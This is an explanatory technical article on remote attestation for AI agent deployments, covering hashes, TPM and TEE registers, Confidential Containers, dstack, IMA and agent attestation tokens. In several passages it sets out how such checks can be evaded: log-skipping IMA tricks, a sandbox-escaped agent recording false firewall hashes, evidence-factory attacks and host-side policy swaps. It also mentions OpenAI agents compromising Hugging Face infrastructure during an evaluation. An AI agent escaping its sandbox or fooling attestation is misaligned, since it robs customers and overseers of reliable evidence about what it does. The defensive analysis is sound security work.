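# Remote attestation of the runtime and network configuration of AI agent deployments: what hash-based evidence can and cannot show

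## What remote attestation is, and what an AI agent deployment consists of

Remote attestation is a way for one computer to give another checkable information about the software it is running and its settings. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Remote attestation matters for agents because the people who rely on them may be unable to inspect the machines they run on. Suppose a company says that its coding agent runs a software version approved by an auditor and can reach only two destinations on the network. A customer who is about to hand over private source code has no account on the company's machines, so they need another way to check these claims.

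In remote attestation, hardware inside the machine that will process the customer's source code signs a statement about what the machine has loaded, and the customer compares that statement with a list of approved values. The statement consists largely of hashes, so its worth depends on which files and settings the machine hashed, and when. The company could also send the customer its configuration files, but nothing would tie them to that machine. An auditor could inspect the machine, but would only see its state during the inspection.

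In August the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would host TRACE, an open specification for hardware-signed records about AI agents. AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the confidential computing vendor OPAQUE and a research institute developed it together. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports OPAQUE's case for the specification, which is that written policies and sandbox configurations do not by themselves prove which controls stayed in force. OPAQUE made this argument after OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face infrastructure during a security evaluation. The argument is sound, although OPAQUE has a commercial interest in it.

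### Hashes

A cryptographic hash function turns a string of bits of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. NIST, the US standards institute, compares the hash to a fingerprint of the file (NIST's glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function*). SHA-256, one of the functions in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the input is a one-line firewall rule or a hundred gigabytes of model weights. The same input always gives the same hash, and any change to the input will almost certainly give a different one.

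"Almost certainly" needs some care. There are more possible files than there are 256-bit strings, so different files with the same hash must exist. The function is useful because nobody can feasibly find them. Write H for the function. NIST distinguishes two searches that should both be hopeless:

- Second preimage: given a file x, find a different file y with H(y) = H(x).
- Collision: find any two different files x and y with H(x) = H(y).

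The difference matters when the operator is the party under suspicion. To replace firewall rules that the auditor wrote without changing the file's hash, the operator needs a second preimage. An operator who writes the file itself needs only a collision, meaning a harmless and a harmful version with the same hash. It can then submit the harmless version and deploy the other. For an ideal 256-bit hash function, finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^128 hash computations and finding a second preimage takes about 2^256, both of which are infeasible.

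If two hashes match, then for practical purposes the two inputs are identical byte for byte, and a cheat cannot construct a different input that would also match. A hash doesn't show what the bytes mean, so a match is reassuring only if somebody has already read the firewall file and recorded its hash. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the firewall behaves differently, because even an extra space in a comment changes the hash completely.

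The word "feasibly" is based only on the failure of known attacks, since no one has proved that faster ones do not exist. AI has begun to find new attacks on other kinds of cryptography. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a way to recover keys of HAWK-256, a test-sized version of a proposed signature scheme, in under four hours on a 96-core server. It also sped up an attack on a weakened form of the AES cipher that has seven of the usual ten rounds, by a factor of 200 to 800. Neither result affects production systems, and neither target is a hash function. Wheatley's *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation about AI's ability* (2026) reports that cryptographers had formed a new group by late November, amid growing speculation about AI and encryption. Attestation relies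 on signatures as well as hashes, so a practical attack on either would undermine it.

### Who produces the evidence and who checks it

In attestation, a measurement is a hash that a machine takes of some software or configuration. The checking party can later compare the measurement with a reference value, which is the hash it expects for an approved component. Evidence is the signed statement about the machine's state that contains the measurements.

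The usual names for the parties come from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it in January 2023 as an informational document, not a binding standard, but later specifications, including TRACE, have adopted its roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises the evidence against reference values and a policy, and issues a result. The relying party uses that result to make a decision, such as whether to send confidential data. In the opening case, the operator's machine is the attester and the customer is the relying party. The verifier could be an auditing firm, a cloud service, or a program on the customer's own laptop, since one party may hold several roles.

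The verifier also relies on an endorser and a reference value provider. The endorser, typically the chip manufacturer, vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence. The reference value provider supplies the expected hashes. If the operator is the only source of reference values, a match shows the customer only that the machine runs what the operator intended.

Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier and gets back a result, which it can show to any relying party as a traveller shows a passport. In the background-check model, the attester sends the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. A suspicious relying party can therefore choose the verifier itself. The passport model spares the relying party a call to the verifier, but the attester can keep the result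 and present it later, when the machine may have changed.

The same document distinguishes trust, a choice one party makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system. It also describes an attested machine as being in a good state "for some value of 'good'". The verifier's policy defines what counts as good, and the mathematics does not show whether that policy is sensible.

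### The hardware

The customer has no reason to believe a list of hashes signed by the operator's own software, because that software could be written to sign any list. The list has to be signed by something whose signature the software cannot forge.

The older technology for remote attestation is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs them on request. When the machine starts, the firmware hashes the bootloader before running it, and the bootloader hashes the kernel. Each sends the hash it computed to the TPM, which keeps the hashes in registers that software can extend but cannot freely overwrite. *Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026) lists what an organisation can check about a remote machine this way: the expected hardware, firmware, kernel and initial boot image, in some set-ups the root filesystem, and any further checks the organisation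 defines.

Secure boot refuses to start a component without an accepted signature, whereas measured boot lets every component start and records what started. Measured boot can therefore expose a malicious driver with a valid signature, which secure boot would let through. Wisehart's claim that the organisation knows the exact state of the host after a reboot is fair for the measured components at startup, but becomes less true the longer the host runs.

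A TPM also relies on another component to supply its values, because it does not inspect the machine itself. Birkholz and colleagues point this out and count the chip and that component together as the environment that produces the evidence. If the component supplies the hash of a clean file and then loads a different file, the TPM will sign the clean hash. The trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the evidence to be true, therefore includes software as well as the chip.

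Cloud computing added another difficulty because the provider runs the hypervisor, the layer that divides one physical computer into virtual machines. An ordinary hypervisor can read and change the memory of every virtual machine it runs. Chip makers responded with the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's software cannot read or change. Early TEEs held a single small program. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, with its own operating system, and AMD and Intel both sell processors that support it. AMD's version encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor and the cloud's administrators cannot read the data, as Poireault explains. The processor can also sign an attestation report about the confidential VM with a key that the hardware protects.

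A TEE keeps the host out of the virtual machine, but it does not stop an agent inside from sending data to the internet. The operator needs network rules to prevent that, and the customer wants to see those rules in the evidence.

### The parts of an agent deployment

The coding agent from the opening can now take a concrete form. It runs in a confidential VM that the operator rents from a public cloud. Rules inside the VM drop all outbound traffic except to two destinations: the API of a commercial model provider, and the operator's internal package mirror, a server with approved copies of open-source software. The customer connects to the VM, checks the evidence, and only then sends the key that decrypts its source code. (The rules also let replies pass on the connection that the customer opened, since otherwise no work could come back.)

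Installing a package involves nearly every part of this deployment. The agent program sends its conversation to the model and receives a request to install the package. It passes the request to one of its tools, a shell, which runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment with its own view of the files and no administrator rights. The sandbox shares the VM's kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every file access and every network packet. An eBPF program, a small program that the operator loaded into the running kernel, blocks all connections from the sandbox except those to the egress proxy.

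The egress proxy is a separate process that forwards outgoing requests. It checks the requested host name against an allowlist of two names and looks up the matching address in a local file. Its packets then go through the packet filter, the kernel's table of firewall rules, which works on addresses and ports, not host names. Outside the VM, the packets cross the cloud network, which applies further firewall and routing rules, and arrive at the mirror. The egress policy, the rules that fix which outside destinations the deployment may contact, is therefore spread over several places and formats.

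| Part | In the running example | Inside the VM? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent program and tools | Container with the agent, a shell and a package installer | Yes | The operator, with a new container image |
| Model | Commercial model behind a remote API | No | The model provider |
| Sandbox | Restricted container that can reach only the proxy | Yes | Administrator processes in the VM |
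| Kernel | Linux, with one eBPF program on the sandbox's connections | Yes | The operator at start; administrator processes afterwards |
| Packet filter | Drops outbound packets except to two addresses | Yes | Administrator processes in the VM |
| Egress proxy | Allowlist of two host names | Yes | Administrator processes in the VM |
| Cloud network | The provider's firewall and routing rules | No | The operator, through the cloud's console, and the cloud provider |

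Hashes that the VM takes of its own contents do not cover the two parts outside it. For the cloud network, the customer would need evidence from the cloud provider. For the model, the available evidence depends on the type of deployment. An operator who runs an open-weight model locally can hash the file of weights. An operator who calls a remote API has an address and a model name, and the provider can serve a different model under both without changing anything in the VM. Model makers do publish model cards, which describe a model's training and intended use, but *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

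Otsuka and colleagues also distinguish between the identities of the model, the agent and the workload. The model is the trained artefact. The agent is a particular configuration of it, with a system prompt (the standing instructions), a set of tools and some credentials. The workload is one running process or container. Thousands of workloads can run the same agent configuration, and two agents built on the same weights can behave quite differently. An operator who proves which weights it uses has therefore shown little about the prompt or the tools. Most of the weaknesses that Otsuka and colleagues describe arise at the level of the agent, where an attacker can inject instructions into a prompt, steal a credential or abuse a tool without changing the model.

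The draft TRACE format has a similar division. A sample record in *TRACE v0.1*, the project's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, has separate entries for the model, the runtime measurement, the policy and a transcript of tool calls. It has no separate entry for firewall rules or network settings, so an operator would have to include those in the policy bundle or the runtime measurement. The sample also lists a hash of an Anthropic model's weights. Anthropic does not publish its weights, so an operator who uses the model through an API could not compute the hash and would have to get it from the provider.

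### The MITRE framework

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general scheme that sorts evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers whether the workload runs in a genuine TEE with known-good firmware. The image layer covers whether the software loaded there is what the operator intended, and the runtime layer covers whether the system has stayed uncompromised and behaved as expected since it started. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, wrote the framework with Fr0ntierX and Invary, two companies that sell products in this field. It is still a public review draft (version 0.9.6, May 2026), which MITRE (2026) released for comment in July. The comment period closed on 31 August.

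In the running example, the processor's signature and firmware version belong to the platform layer, and the kernel and the agent's container belong to the image layer. For the runtime layer, the draft recommends fresh evidence every 60 seconds by default. Its list includes a sensor that records outbound connection attempts, which the verifier compares with an egress allowlist. This item is directly relevant to the operator's second statement. The record covers only what the agent tried while the sensor was working, whereas a hash of the loaded firewall rules also gives evidence about packets the agent has not yet sent, for as long as those rules stay in place.

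## How a hash becomes part of hardware-signed evidence

An attestation report has room for only a few hashes, but a machine may load dozens of components before an agent starts. Hardware solves this with extend-only measurement registers, called PCRs in a TPM and RTMRs in TDX, Intel's technology for confidential VMs.

### Extending a register and replaying the log

When software sends a measurement to a register, the hardware computes

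new = H(old || measurement)

where || joins two strings end to end. The result replaces the old value. On TDX, a program sends a measurement by writing 48 bytes to a special file. Linux kernel documentation (2025) describes every such write as an extension, so the file offers no way to put a chosen value in the register.

Nobody can work out from the final hash which components went into it, so the software also keeps a log of each measurement and the component it belongs to. The log is an ordinary file that an administrator can edit, but checking it against the register exposes any edit.

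A toy hash function shows how this works. It writes the register's two digits followed by the measurement's two digits, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the register starts at 00 and the VM measures its kernel (17), its firewall rules (42) and the agent's container (58). The register goes from 00 to 17, then to 93 (the remainder of 1742), then to 46 (the remainder of 9358). The hardware signs the 46. The verifier receives the log and repeats the calculation, a step called replay. The table shows the result if the operator edits the log before the verifier receives it.

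| Log that the verifier receives | Register during replay | Matches the signed 46? |
|---|---|---|
| 17, 42, 58 (unedited) | 17, 93, 46 | Yes |
| 17, 58 (firewall rules removed) | 17, 12 | No |
| 17, 58, 42 (order changed) | 17, 12, 78 | No |
| 17, 43, 58 (firewall rules replaced) | 17, 94, 49 | No |

The toy function is so weak that an operator could remove the firewall rules from the log and hide the removal by adding an invented entry with the measurement 10, because 1210 also leaves a remainder of 46.

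This kind of forgery is infeasible with SHA-384, the hash function TDX uses. Suppose two different logs replay to the same final value. If the inputs to H at their last steps differ, those inputs are a collision. If the inputs are the same, the last measurements and the register values before them also match, and the same argument applies one step earlier. Because the logs differ somewhere, working backward must lead to a collision or, if one log is longer, to an input that hashes to the all-zero starting value. A brute-force search for a SHA-384 collision takes about 2^192 hash computations.

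This argument covers only measurements that reached the register. If a program loads new firewall rules without extending the register, neither the register nor the log records the change. Measured boot therefore has each component hash the next one before starting it. A malicious component can still supply false hashes for everything that follows, but it cannot remove its own hash, which is already in the register.

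To collect the evidence, the customer sends a nonce, a random number that shows the response is new. Software in the VM passes the nonce to the hardware, which signs it together with the registers. The customer's verifier checks the signature and the nonce, replays the log, and compares the result with the signed register. A match shows only that the log is genuine. A genuine log can record a kernel that nobody approved, so the verifier must also compare the entries with its reference values. If the whole sequence of entries is predictable, the verifier can skip the log and compare the register with a value computed in advance.

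### Four places for a configuration hash

A report from a confidential VM has up to four fields that could hold the hash of an egress allowlist. A verifier sees each field as a string of bytes covered by the same signature, but different parties write them. The table gives their names on TDX and on SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential VMs.

| Field | SEV-SNP | TDX | Who writes it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
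| Launch measurement | MEASUREMENT | MRTD | The processor's trusted firmware, from the memory that the host loads | During launch |
| Configuration field | HOST_DATA | MRCONFIGID | The host | Once, at launch |
| Runtime register | None | RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Software inside the VM, by extension only | Any time after the start |
| Caller-supplied report data | REPORT_DATA | REPORTDATA | Software inside the VM | With each request for a report |

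The launch measurement covers the VM's initial memory. AMD's specification describes how the host hands over this memory in pages and how the firmware updates a digest for each 4 KB:

new = SHA-384(old || SHA-384(page contents) || page details)

The digest covers each page's type, address and permissions, along with a hash of its contents. The host chooses the pages but the firmware computes the digest, so the host cannot load one kernel and report another. The host can mark a page as unmeasured, and the firmware then records zeros in place of the contents hash. The page's type and address still enter the digest, so a verifier who expected no such page will see a mismatch. Once the launch is complete, the firmware accepts no further pages this way.

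A matching launch measurement proves what the VM started with. If the initial image includes the allowlist, the match covers it too, but an operator who changes one host name then needs a new image and a new reference value.

The configuration field avoids this problem because the host can start the same image with different values in the field. On SEV-SNP, the field is HOST_DATA, a 32-byte value that the firmware copies into the report without interpreting it. AMD lets the VM's owner sign a block containing the expected launch measurement, and the firmware refuses to start a VM that doesn't match. That block has no entry for HOST_DATA, so the owner's signature doesn't restrict the value the host chooses. On TDX, the field is MRCONFIGID, which the Linux documentation describes as 48 bytes of immutable storage.

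A hash in this field proves that the host supplied it at launch and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that any software in the VM read the corresponding file or applied it. To show that, the verifier also needs the launch measurement of an image that checks the file against the field.

Software inside the VM adds each hash to a runtime register after the VM starts, and the order of the entries is fixed. The earlier measurements have to show which software added the hash. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox and gains administrator rights, it can extend the register with the hash of firewall rules that it never loaded, although it cannot erase older entries. AMD's report has no such register. *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes* (Kulke, 2025) points out that system builders can add one in software that runs at a higher privilege level than the VM's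 ordinary kernel. The customer then has to trust that software as well.

Caller-supplied report data gives the weakest support for a claim about configuration, even though the processor's signature covers it along with the rest of the report. On SEV-SNP, software in the VM sends the firmware a request containing up to 64 bytes that it chooses. A key that only the VM and the firmware hold protects the request as it passes through the hypervisor, so the hypervisor cannot alter it undetected. The host can also request a report about the VM, but the firmware then fills the 64 bytes with zeros and marks the report as requested by the host.

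These protections establish only that the data came from inside the TEE. A program in the VM can put the hash of the auditor's firewall rules in this field while the kernel enforces other rules, or none, and the signature will still be valid. The field is meant for a nonce, or for the hash of a key that ties the report to a connection. If an operator puts a configuration hash there instead, the customer has to trust that the program that requested the report supplied the hash of the configuration actually in use. That may be enough if the launch measurement and the registers identify the program and the customer has reviewed its code.

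### Initdata in Confidential Containers

The open-source project Confidential Containers shows how the configuration field and the launch measurement work together. It runs each Kubernetes pod in its own confidential VM. (Kubernetes manages containers, and a pod is the smallest group of containers it starts together.) While the VM is running, Kubernetes creates, changes and deletes containers on command. It also adjusts the pod description that the user wrote. A launch measurement alone does not cover those later commands.

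Kulke considers logging every command so that a verifier can replay the log. But some TEEs have no runtime register for this, and the verifier cannot predict the parts of commands that depend on the environment. The project instead puts a policy inside the VM that rejects commands by default. A policy might allow only a container image with a particular hash, but also allow environment variables whose names begin with SERVICE_. The Kata agent, which is a management program and not an AI agent, enforces the policy.

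Many customers can share one VM image, but each workload needs its own policy. The policy therefore arrives separately, in a file called initdata. Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* describes a file that can also hold the address of the key service and settings for fetching container images. On TDX and SEV-SNP the process runs as follows:

1. The operator attaches the initdata file to the pod's description.
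2. The host writes the file's hash into HOST_DATA or MRCONFIGID and launches the VM.
3. Software in the VM hashes the file it received and compares the result with the hardware field. If they differ, the pod does not start.
4. The customer's verifier checks the signed report, including this field, and the key service releases secrets only if the hash is acceptable.

Suppose the operator loosens the policy to run commands inside the agent's container. If the host writes the old hash into the configuration field, the VM detects the mismatch and stops. If it writes the new hash, the VM starts, but the verifier rejects the value and the customer withholds the decryption key. The operator could also remove the check from the VM image and write the old hash. The configuration field would then look correct, but the launch measurement would no longer match the expected value.

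kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), an account by a company that tested this set-up with IBM Research, describes the attempt with the new hash and places initdata's hash inside the launch measurement. The project's own documentation puts it in a separate field. This matters in practice, because a verifier that compared only the launch measurement would accept any policy at all.

The *Initdata Specification* has the host drop the last 16 bytes of a 48-byte SHA-384 hash to fit it into the 32-byte HOST_DATA field. Finding a collision in the shortened hash would still take about 2^128 computations. The hash covers the whole file as written, so the same settings in JSON and in TOML give different hashes. The host can read the file, so the file is unsuitable for secrets. On platforms with a virtual TPM, software in the VM extends PCR 8 with the hash after launch, so the evidence there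 is a runtime measurement.

A matching initdata hash also gives no more protection than the policy it covers. One example policy in the specification forbids commands inside the container but allows the host to update the VM's network interfaces and routes. Under that policy, the host could change the coding agent's routes without changing any hash in the report. kvant warns about another setting that lets the host replace the policy after launch, in which case HOST_DATA would still hold the hash of the original. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* tells administrators not to use the permissive default policy in production, and to disable at least the command that runs programs inside a container.

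Initdata also helps with a weakness in report data. Confidential Containers offers an optional local interface through which a container can request evidence, but the project warns that this can expose a workload to "evidence factory" attacks. Different workloads may run on the same trusted base, so an attacker's container could obtain a genuine report that contains data the attacker chose and looks like a report from the customer's workload. If the two workloads have different initdata, the verifier can tell their reports apart.

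### The deployment file in dstack

dstack, an open-source system for running Docker applications in TDX confidential VMs, records its deployment file in a runtime register. The file, app-compose.json, describes the containers and how to start them. Its SHA-256 hash is the compose hash.

The measurements build up in order as the VM starts. According to dstack's attestation guide, MRTD holds the measurement of the virtual firmware. The firmware records the virtual hardware in RTMR0 and the kernel in RTMR1, and the kernel records its command line and initial boot image in RTMR2. Code in the boot image then extends RTMR3 with the compose hash and other details of the application. A verifier can build the system from source and calculate MRTD and RTMR0 to RTMR2 in advance if it has the VM's processor count and memory size.

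RTMR3 is less predictable. Phala's *How to Verify Your Application with MR-CONFIG-ID* (2026), a tutorial from a company that hosts dstack applications, lists ten entries that the VM adds during startup. Each entry goes through two hashes:

digest = SHA-384(type || ":" || name || ":" || payload)

new = SHA-384(old || digest)

The name is part of the input, so nobody can relabel an entry as the compose hash afterwards. Another entry is the measurement of the key management service that the VM reached during startup. That measurement can vary between boots, so the final value of RTMR3 can too, even when the operator has changed nothing. The verifier therefore needs the whole log and has to check the relevant entries one by one.

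Unlike a single configuration field, the log records the startup. zkSecurity, which audited dstack, notes that the VM records the compose hash before it generates or receives its keys. A key service can therefore inspect the hash before releasing any keys. Applications can also use RTMR3 to record later events, whereas HOST_DATA and MRCONFIGID are fixed at launch.

Both designs rely on the measured image inside the VM, but for different steps. In Confidential Containers, the host supplies the hash and the image must check the file against it. In dstack, the image calculates the hash and must record it correctly. In both cases, the hash is weak evidence unless the verifier has also identified the image.

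Phala now recommends MRCONFIGID for checking an application's identity, because identical configurations give identical values. The host's virtual machine software writes the field before the VM boots. The field's 48 bytes consist of a version number, a 32-byte hash and 15 bytes of padding. The hash is either the compose hash or a hash that covers the compose hash, the application's identifier and the source of its keys.

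The tutorial's complete example program checks the quote's signature, compares MRCONFIGID with the expected value, and prints "Application identity verified." These checks are not enough on their own, because an operator who controls the host could set MRCONFIGID to the expected value and boot a different image. The customer should also compare MRTD and RTMR0 through RTMR2 with known values, as dstack's guide instructs, and make sure that the approved image rejects a deployment file that doesn't match MRCONFIGID.

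A smaller problem in the same tutorial is that the text specifies the Keccak-256 hash function, while the sample code calls SHA3-256, a related function that produces a different hash from the same input. If the host follows the text and the verifier follows the code, the verifier will reject a correct configuration.

For the coding agent, an operator could include a script in the deployment file that installs the firewall rules before the containers start. The compose hash would then cover the script's text, but it would not show whether the script succeeded or which rules the kernel holds an hour later.

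### Token formats and their network claims

AMD and Intel lay out their reports differently, which is awkward for a customer who deals with both. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which the IETF published as RFC 9711 in April 2025, provides a common format. A token is a signed set of claims, such as a nonce, a device identifier or a software name, encoded in JSON or in CBOR, a compact binary format. One token can contain others, so a token for the platform can hold one for the VM, which can hold one for the agent. EAT has a general claim for measurements that could carry the hash of a firewall file, but no dedicated claims for firewall rules, routes or DNS settings.

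Messous, Morand and Liu (2026) propose 13 additional claims in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*. The February version of this Internet-Draft is an individual proposal that the IETF has not endorsed, and it expires on 27 August 2026. Some of the claims hold hashes, including those of the model's weights and of its input policy. Others are plain text, including the data retention policy and a list of the agent's capabilities.

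Two of the draft's claims concern the network. The allowed-apis claim lists the endpoints the agent may call. The allowed-slice-types claim lists the kinds of network slice, or virtual network, the agent may use on 5G and 6G networks. The draft has no claims for firewall rules, egress allowlists, routes, DNS settings or eBPF programs.

Messous and colleagues distinguish their draft from a rival proposal by its "measurable, cryptographically verifiable claims". That description fits the model hash but not allowed-apis, which is a list of permissions with no link to the mechanism that enforces them. In the coding agent's token, the list would contain the model provider's API and the package mirror. The token would look the same even if the packet filter let traffic through to anywhere else.

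The draft recommends tying claims to hardware "where available", so a token can be valid without hardware backing. In the draft's example of nested tokens, the AI operator signs the part about the agent. If that part includes allowed-apis, the customer has the operator's signed promise about the agent's destinations, which is useful in a dispute but doesn't measure the firewall. An operator could add private claims for the hashes of its firewall rules and allowlist, but the customer's verifier would then need separate documentation of what each hash covers and which software computed it.

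## Hashing the agent's software, and knowing which hash to expect

The customer can check the coding agent's software only if the evidence covers everything that runs in the VM and somebody reliable has recorded what each hash stands for. Hashing works well for files that the operator prepared before the VM started, but much less well for a coding agent, whose job is to produce new code.

### From the kernel to the container

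The evidence includes hashes of the kernel, its command line and the initial boot image, recorded during startup. dstack stores them in RTMR1 and RTMR2. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a protocol for attesting applications that call a TEE, uses a TPM layout with the command line in PCR 8 and the kernel and boot image in PCR 9.

The main file system may hold many gigabytes, and hashing all of it would delay every start. Linux's dm-verity feature avoids this delay with a tree of hashes. The VM image's builder splits the file system into 4 KB blocks and hashes each one, then packs the hashes into new blocks and hashes those, repeating until a single root hash remains. The root hash goes on the kernel's command line, so the startup evidence covers it. Whenever the kernel reads a block from disk, it checks the block against the tree. For a 1 GB file system with 32-byte hashes, this takes at most four hash computations.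 The file system has to be read-only, since any change would require a new root hash.

This check matters in a confidential VM because the host supplies the virtual disk. If a malicious host supplies the approved bytes when the VM hashes a file but different bytes when the VM reads it again, dm-verity detects the change.

The agent's container usually comes from a registry, a server that stores container images. An image consists of several archives, called layers, and some settings. A short text file, the manifest, lists the hashes of the layers and the settings. The SHA-256 hash of the manifest is the image digest. Spina and colleagues require the evidence to include the digest of every container in the TEE.

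Developers more often refer to an image by a tag, such as agent:1.4. A tag is not enough for attestation, because the registry's owner can move it to a different image at any time. If the deployment file names agent:1.4, the operator can upload a new agent under that tag and restart the VM. The file's hash still matches, but the VM now runs different software. If the file names the digest instead, the container software hashes the manifest and layers it downloads and rejects any that don't match. The customer therefore has to read the deployment file once to check that it names a digest, as well as compare its hash.

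### Files that IMA measures

The Linux Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) extends measurement to individual files. When a process runs a program or loads a shared library, the kernel hashes the file, adds the hash and the file's path to a log, and extends a register. In *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a verifier replays the log and then applies a policy to each entry. The policy may accept several hashes for one path, to allow for different versions, or reject the hashes of libraries with known vulnerabilities.

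Measurement does not stop anything from running. A separate IMA function, appraisal, compares a file's hash with a stored reference value and denies access if they differ.

Gedela and Yaswanth (2026), in *TPM-Attest*, tested IMA with a TPM as a way to keep cheaters out of online games. They ran 100 sessions for each of five kinds of tampering: a substituted program, a shortened log, duplicated log entries, replayed evidence and an emulated TPM. The server rejected all 500. However, each kind of tampering fails the same fixed check every time, so 500 sessions are not much more informative than five.

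The server blocked four of their six attacks on a demonstration game: replacing the game's program, editing the log, replaying old evidence and emulating the TPM. It missed the other two, which gave IMA no file to hash. One used a debugger to write into the running game's memory, and the other put machine code into memory without loading it from a file.

IMA also has a weakness with ordinary files, because it normally logs a given file only once between restarts. Wang (2025) experimented with IMA and Keylime, an open-source attestation tool, and described two ways to exploit this. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* describes an exclude list of paths whose hashes the verifier does not compare. In the first attack, an attacker runs a program in an excluded directory and then moves it to another directory on the same file system. IMA treats the program as already measured and adds no entry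 for the new path.

The second starts with a normal security update. The machine has run a vulnerable version of a program and then the corrected one, so the log contains both. The attacker then puts the vulnerable version back at the same path and runs it, which never produced a third entry in Wang's tests. A kernel developer replied that people had discussed measuring files again after a set time, but nobody had submitted the code.

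Researchers have extended IMA in several ways, for example to cover text files it would otherwise miss. *PDRIMA* (2025) reviews these extensions and points out that they all still depend on an intact kernel.

### Model weights, system prompts and guardrails

A file of model weights can exceed 100 GB. Hashing 100 GB at 2 GB per second takes 50 seconds, and the VM would have to finish before the model could answer anything. Spina and colleagues consider this delay unacceptable. Their draft treats weights as data, not as executable code, and protects them with authenticated encryption.

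Authenticated encryption uses a secret key to produce an encrypted file and a short tag. Decryption fails if anyone without the key has changed even one bit. The key service sends the key only after it has accepted the VM's evidence. The VM then decrypts and checks the weights in the same pass, so the check adds little time. AES-GCM, the most common method of this kind, can encrypt at most about 64 GB in one operation, so the software has to split larger files into pieces. It must also authenticate the number and order of the pieces, or the host could drop or rearrange them.

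The draft describes authenticated encryption of the weights as giving the same assurance as hashing them. That is true against the host, which does not have the key, but not against the operator, who may have it. Anyone with the key can encrypt different weights and produce a valid tag, and an older model encrypted under the same key will also pass. Under the draft, the evidence should include a digest of the encrypted file, but this digest changes whenever the operator encrypts the same weights again, so the customer cannot compare it with a hash from the model's publisher. For that comparison, the customer needs another of the draft's controls, the publisher's signature over a manifest of the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model) and the configuration.

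System prompts and guardrails, such as content filters and safety policies, are small enough to hash directly. In the draft, IMA measures their files when the software loads them. If a developer writes the rules into the program's source code instead, the image digest covers them, but it also changes whenever any other part of the program changes. Spina and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the rules in separate files.

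A prompt can also reach the agent by a route that neither method covers. The operator may store it in a database, download it at startup, or pass it in an environment variable that the container policy leaves open. Even when the prompt is in a measured file, the log shows only that a process opened the file, and the customer has to know the agent's code to conclude that the agent sent its contents to the model. (Whether the model then obeys the prompt is a separate matter.)

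*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) also ties the hashes to individual outputs. Bicakci proposes that a funding agency run its evaluation model in a TEE and sign a record for each application. The record links the measurements of the model and the scoring rubric to hashes of the application and to the resulting evaluation. An auditor could then check that two applications were scored with the same rubric, even if the agency keeps the rubric secret. Bicakci does not claim that the resulting score is fair.

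### Code and text that arrive during the task

The customer asks the coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent writes a script, fix.py, and runs "python fix.py". The kernel starts Python, so IMA logs the hash of the Python interpreter, which matches its reference value. Python then opens the script as an ordinary file. Wang reported that IMA measures a script when a user runs it directly, but logs only the interpreter when the user passes the script to one. An operator could configure IMA to measure every file that a process reads, but Wang expected this to be unbearably slow.

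Newer kernels offer a partial solution. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes how an interpreter can query the kernel about whether a script is allowed to run, and IMA can use that query to measure the script. This works only if the interpreter is written to make the query. It also doesn't cover code that the agent passes to Python as text on the command line, because there is no file to check. Interpreters are supposed to refuse such text when a separate setting is on.

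A script can also change in the gap between the kernel's check and the moment the interpreter reads it. *Add O_DENY_WRITE* (Salaün, 2025) proposed that the kernel block changes to the file during this gap, but another kernel developer rejected the idea. In the same discussion, Roberto Sassu, who works on IMA, explained that a process could open the script for writing before the check, wait for IMA to hash the harmless contents, and then change them. IMA would not detect the change, and the attestation would succeed. Sassu suggested an additional check in IMA that should close the gap.

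Even with better measurement, the customer would face a harder problem, because nobody has a reference value for a script that the agent wrote ten seconds ago. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes an experiment with a script that was missing from Keylime's list of approved files. Keylime detected the script in under a second when it ran, and about three seconds later the other servers had cut off the machine. This is a good result for a server with fixed duties, but the coding agent would set off the same alarm during its first task.

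The verifier therefore has to tolerate unknown scripts in the agent's working directory. That reopens the first of Wang's loopholes, unless the sandbox prevents the agent from moving files elsewhere. For code in the working directory, the customer has to rely on the sandbox and the egress policy, which limit what any script the agent writes can do, rather than on the script's identity.

Other material that arrives during a task raises related problems:

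- Packages from the operator's mirror existed before the task, so the operator can publish their hashes, and the installer can reject anything else. IMA is a poor check here, because a package written in Python consists mostly of files that the interpreter reads.
- Some code exists only in memory. An interpreter can build a piece of code as text and run it at once, and many interpreters compile code while the program runs. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that IMA may miss such code, and recommend monitoring what the process does.
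- A retrieved document can change an agent's behaviour as effectively as code can. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) warns that a signature shows where a document came from, but not that a model can safely read it.

The MITRE draft proposes a signed list of approved document sources, including hashes of fixed collections. This works better for a company's manuals than for the open web. A deployment can also hash each document as the model receives it, as Bicakci does with grant applications. Those hashes help an investigator afterwards, but the customer can't know beforehand which hashes to expect.

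The customer would need evidence from the provider about the model behind the commercial API, and some services have begun to offer such evidence. Bicakci cites a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a confidential VM and publishes which versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt it has approved.

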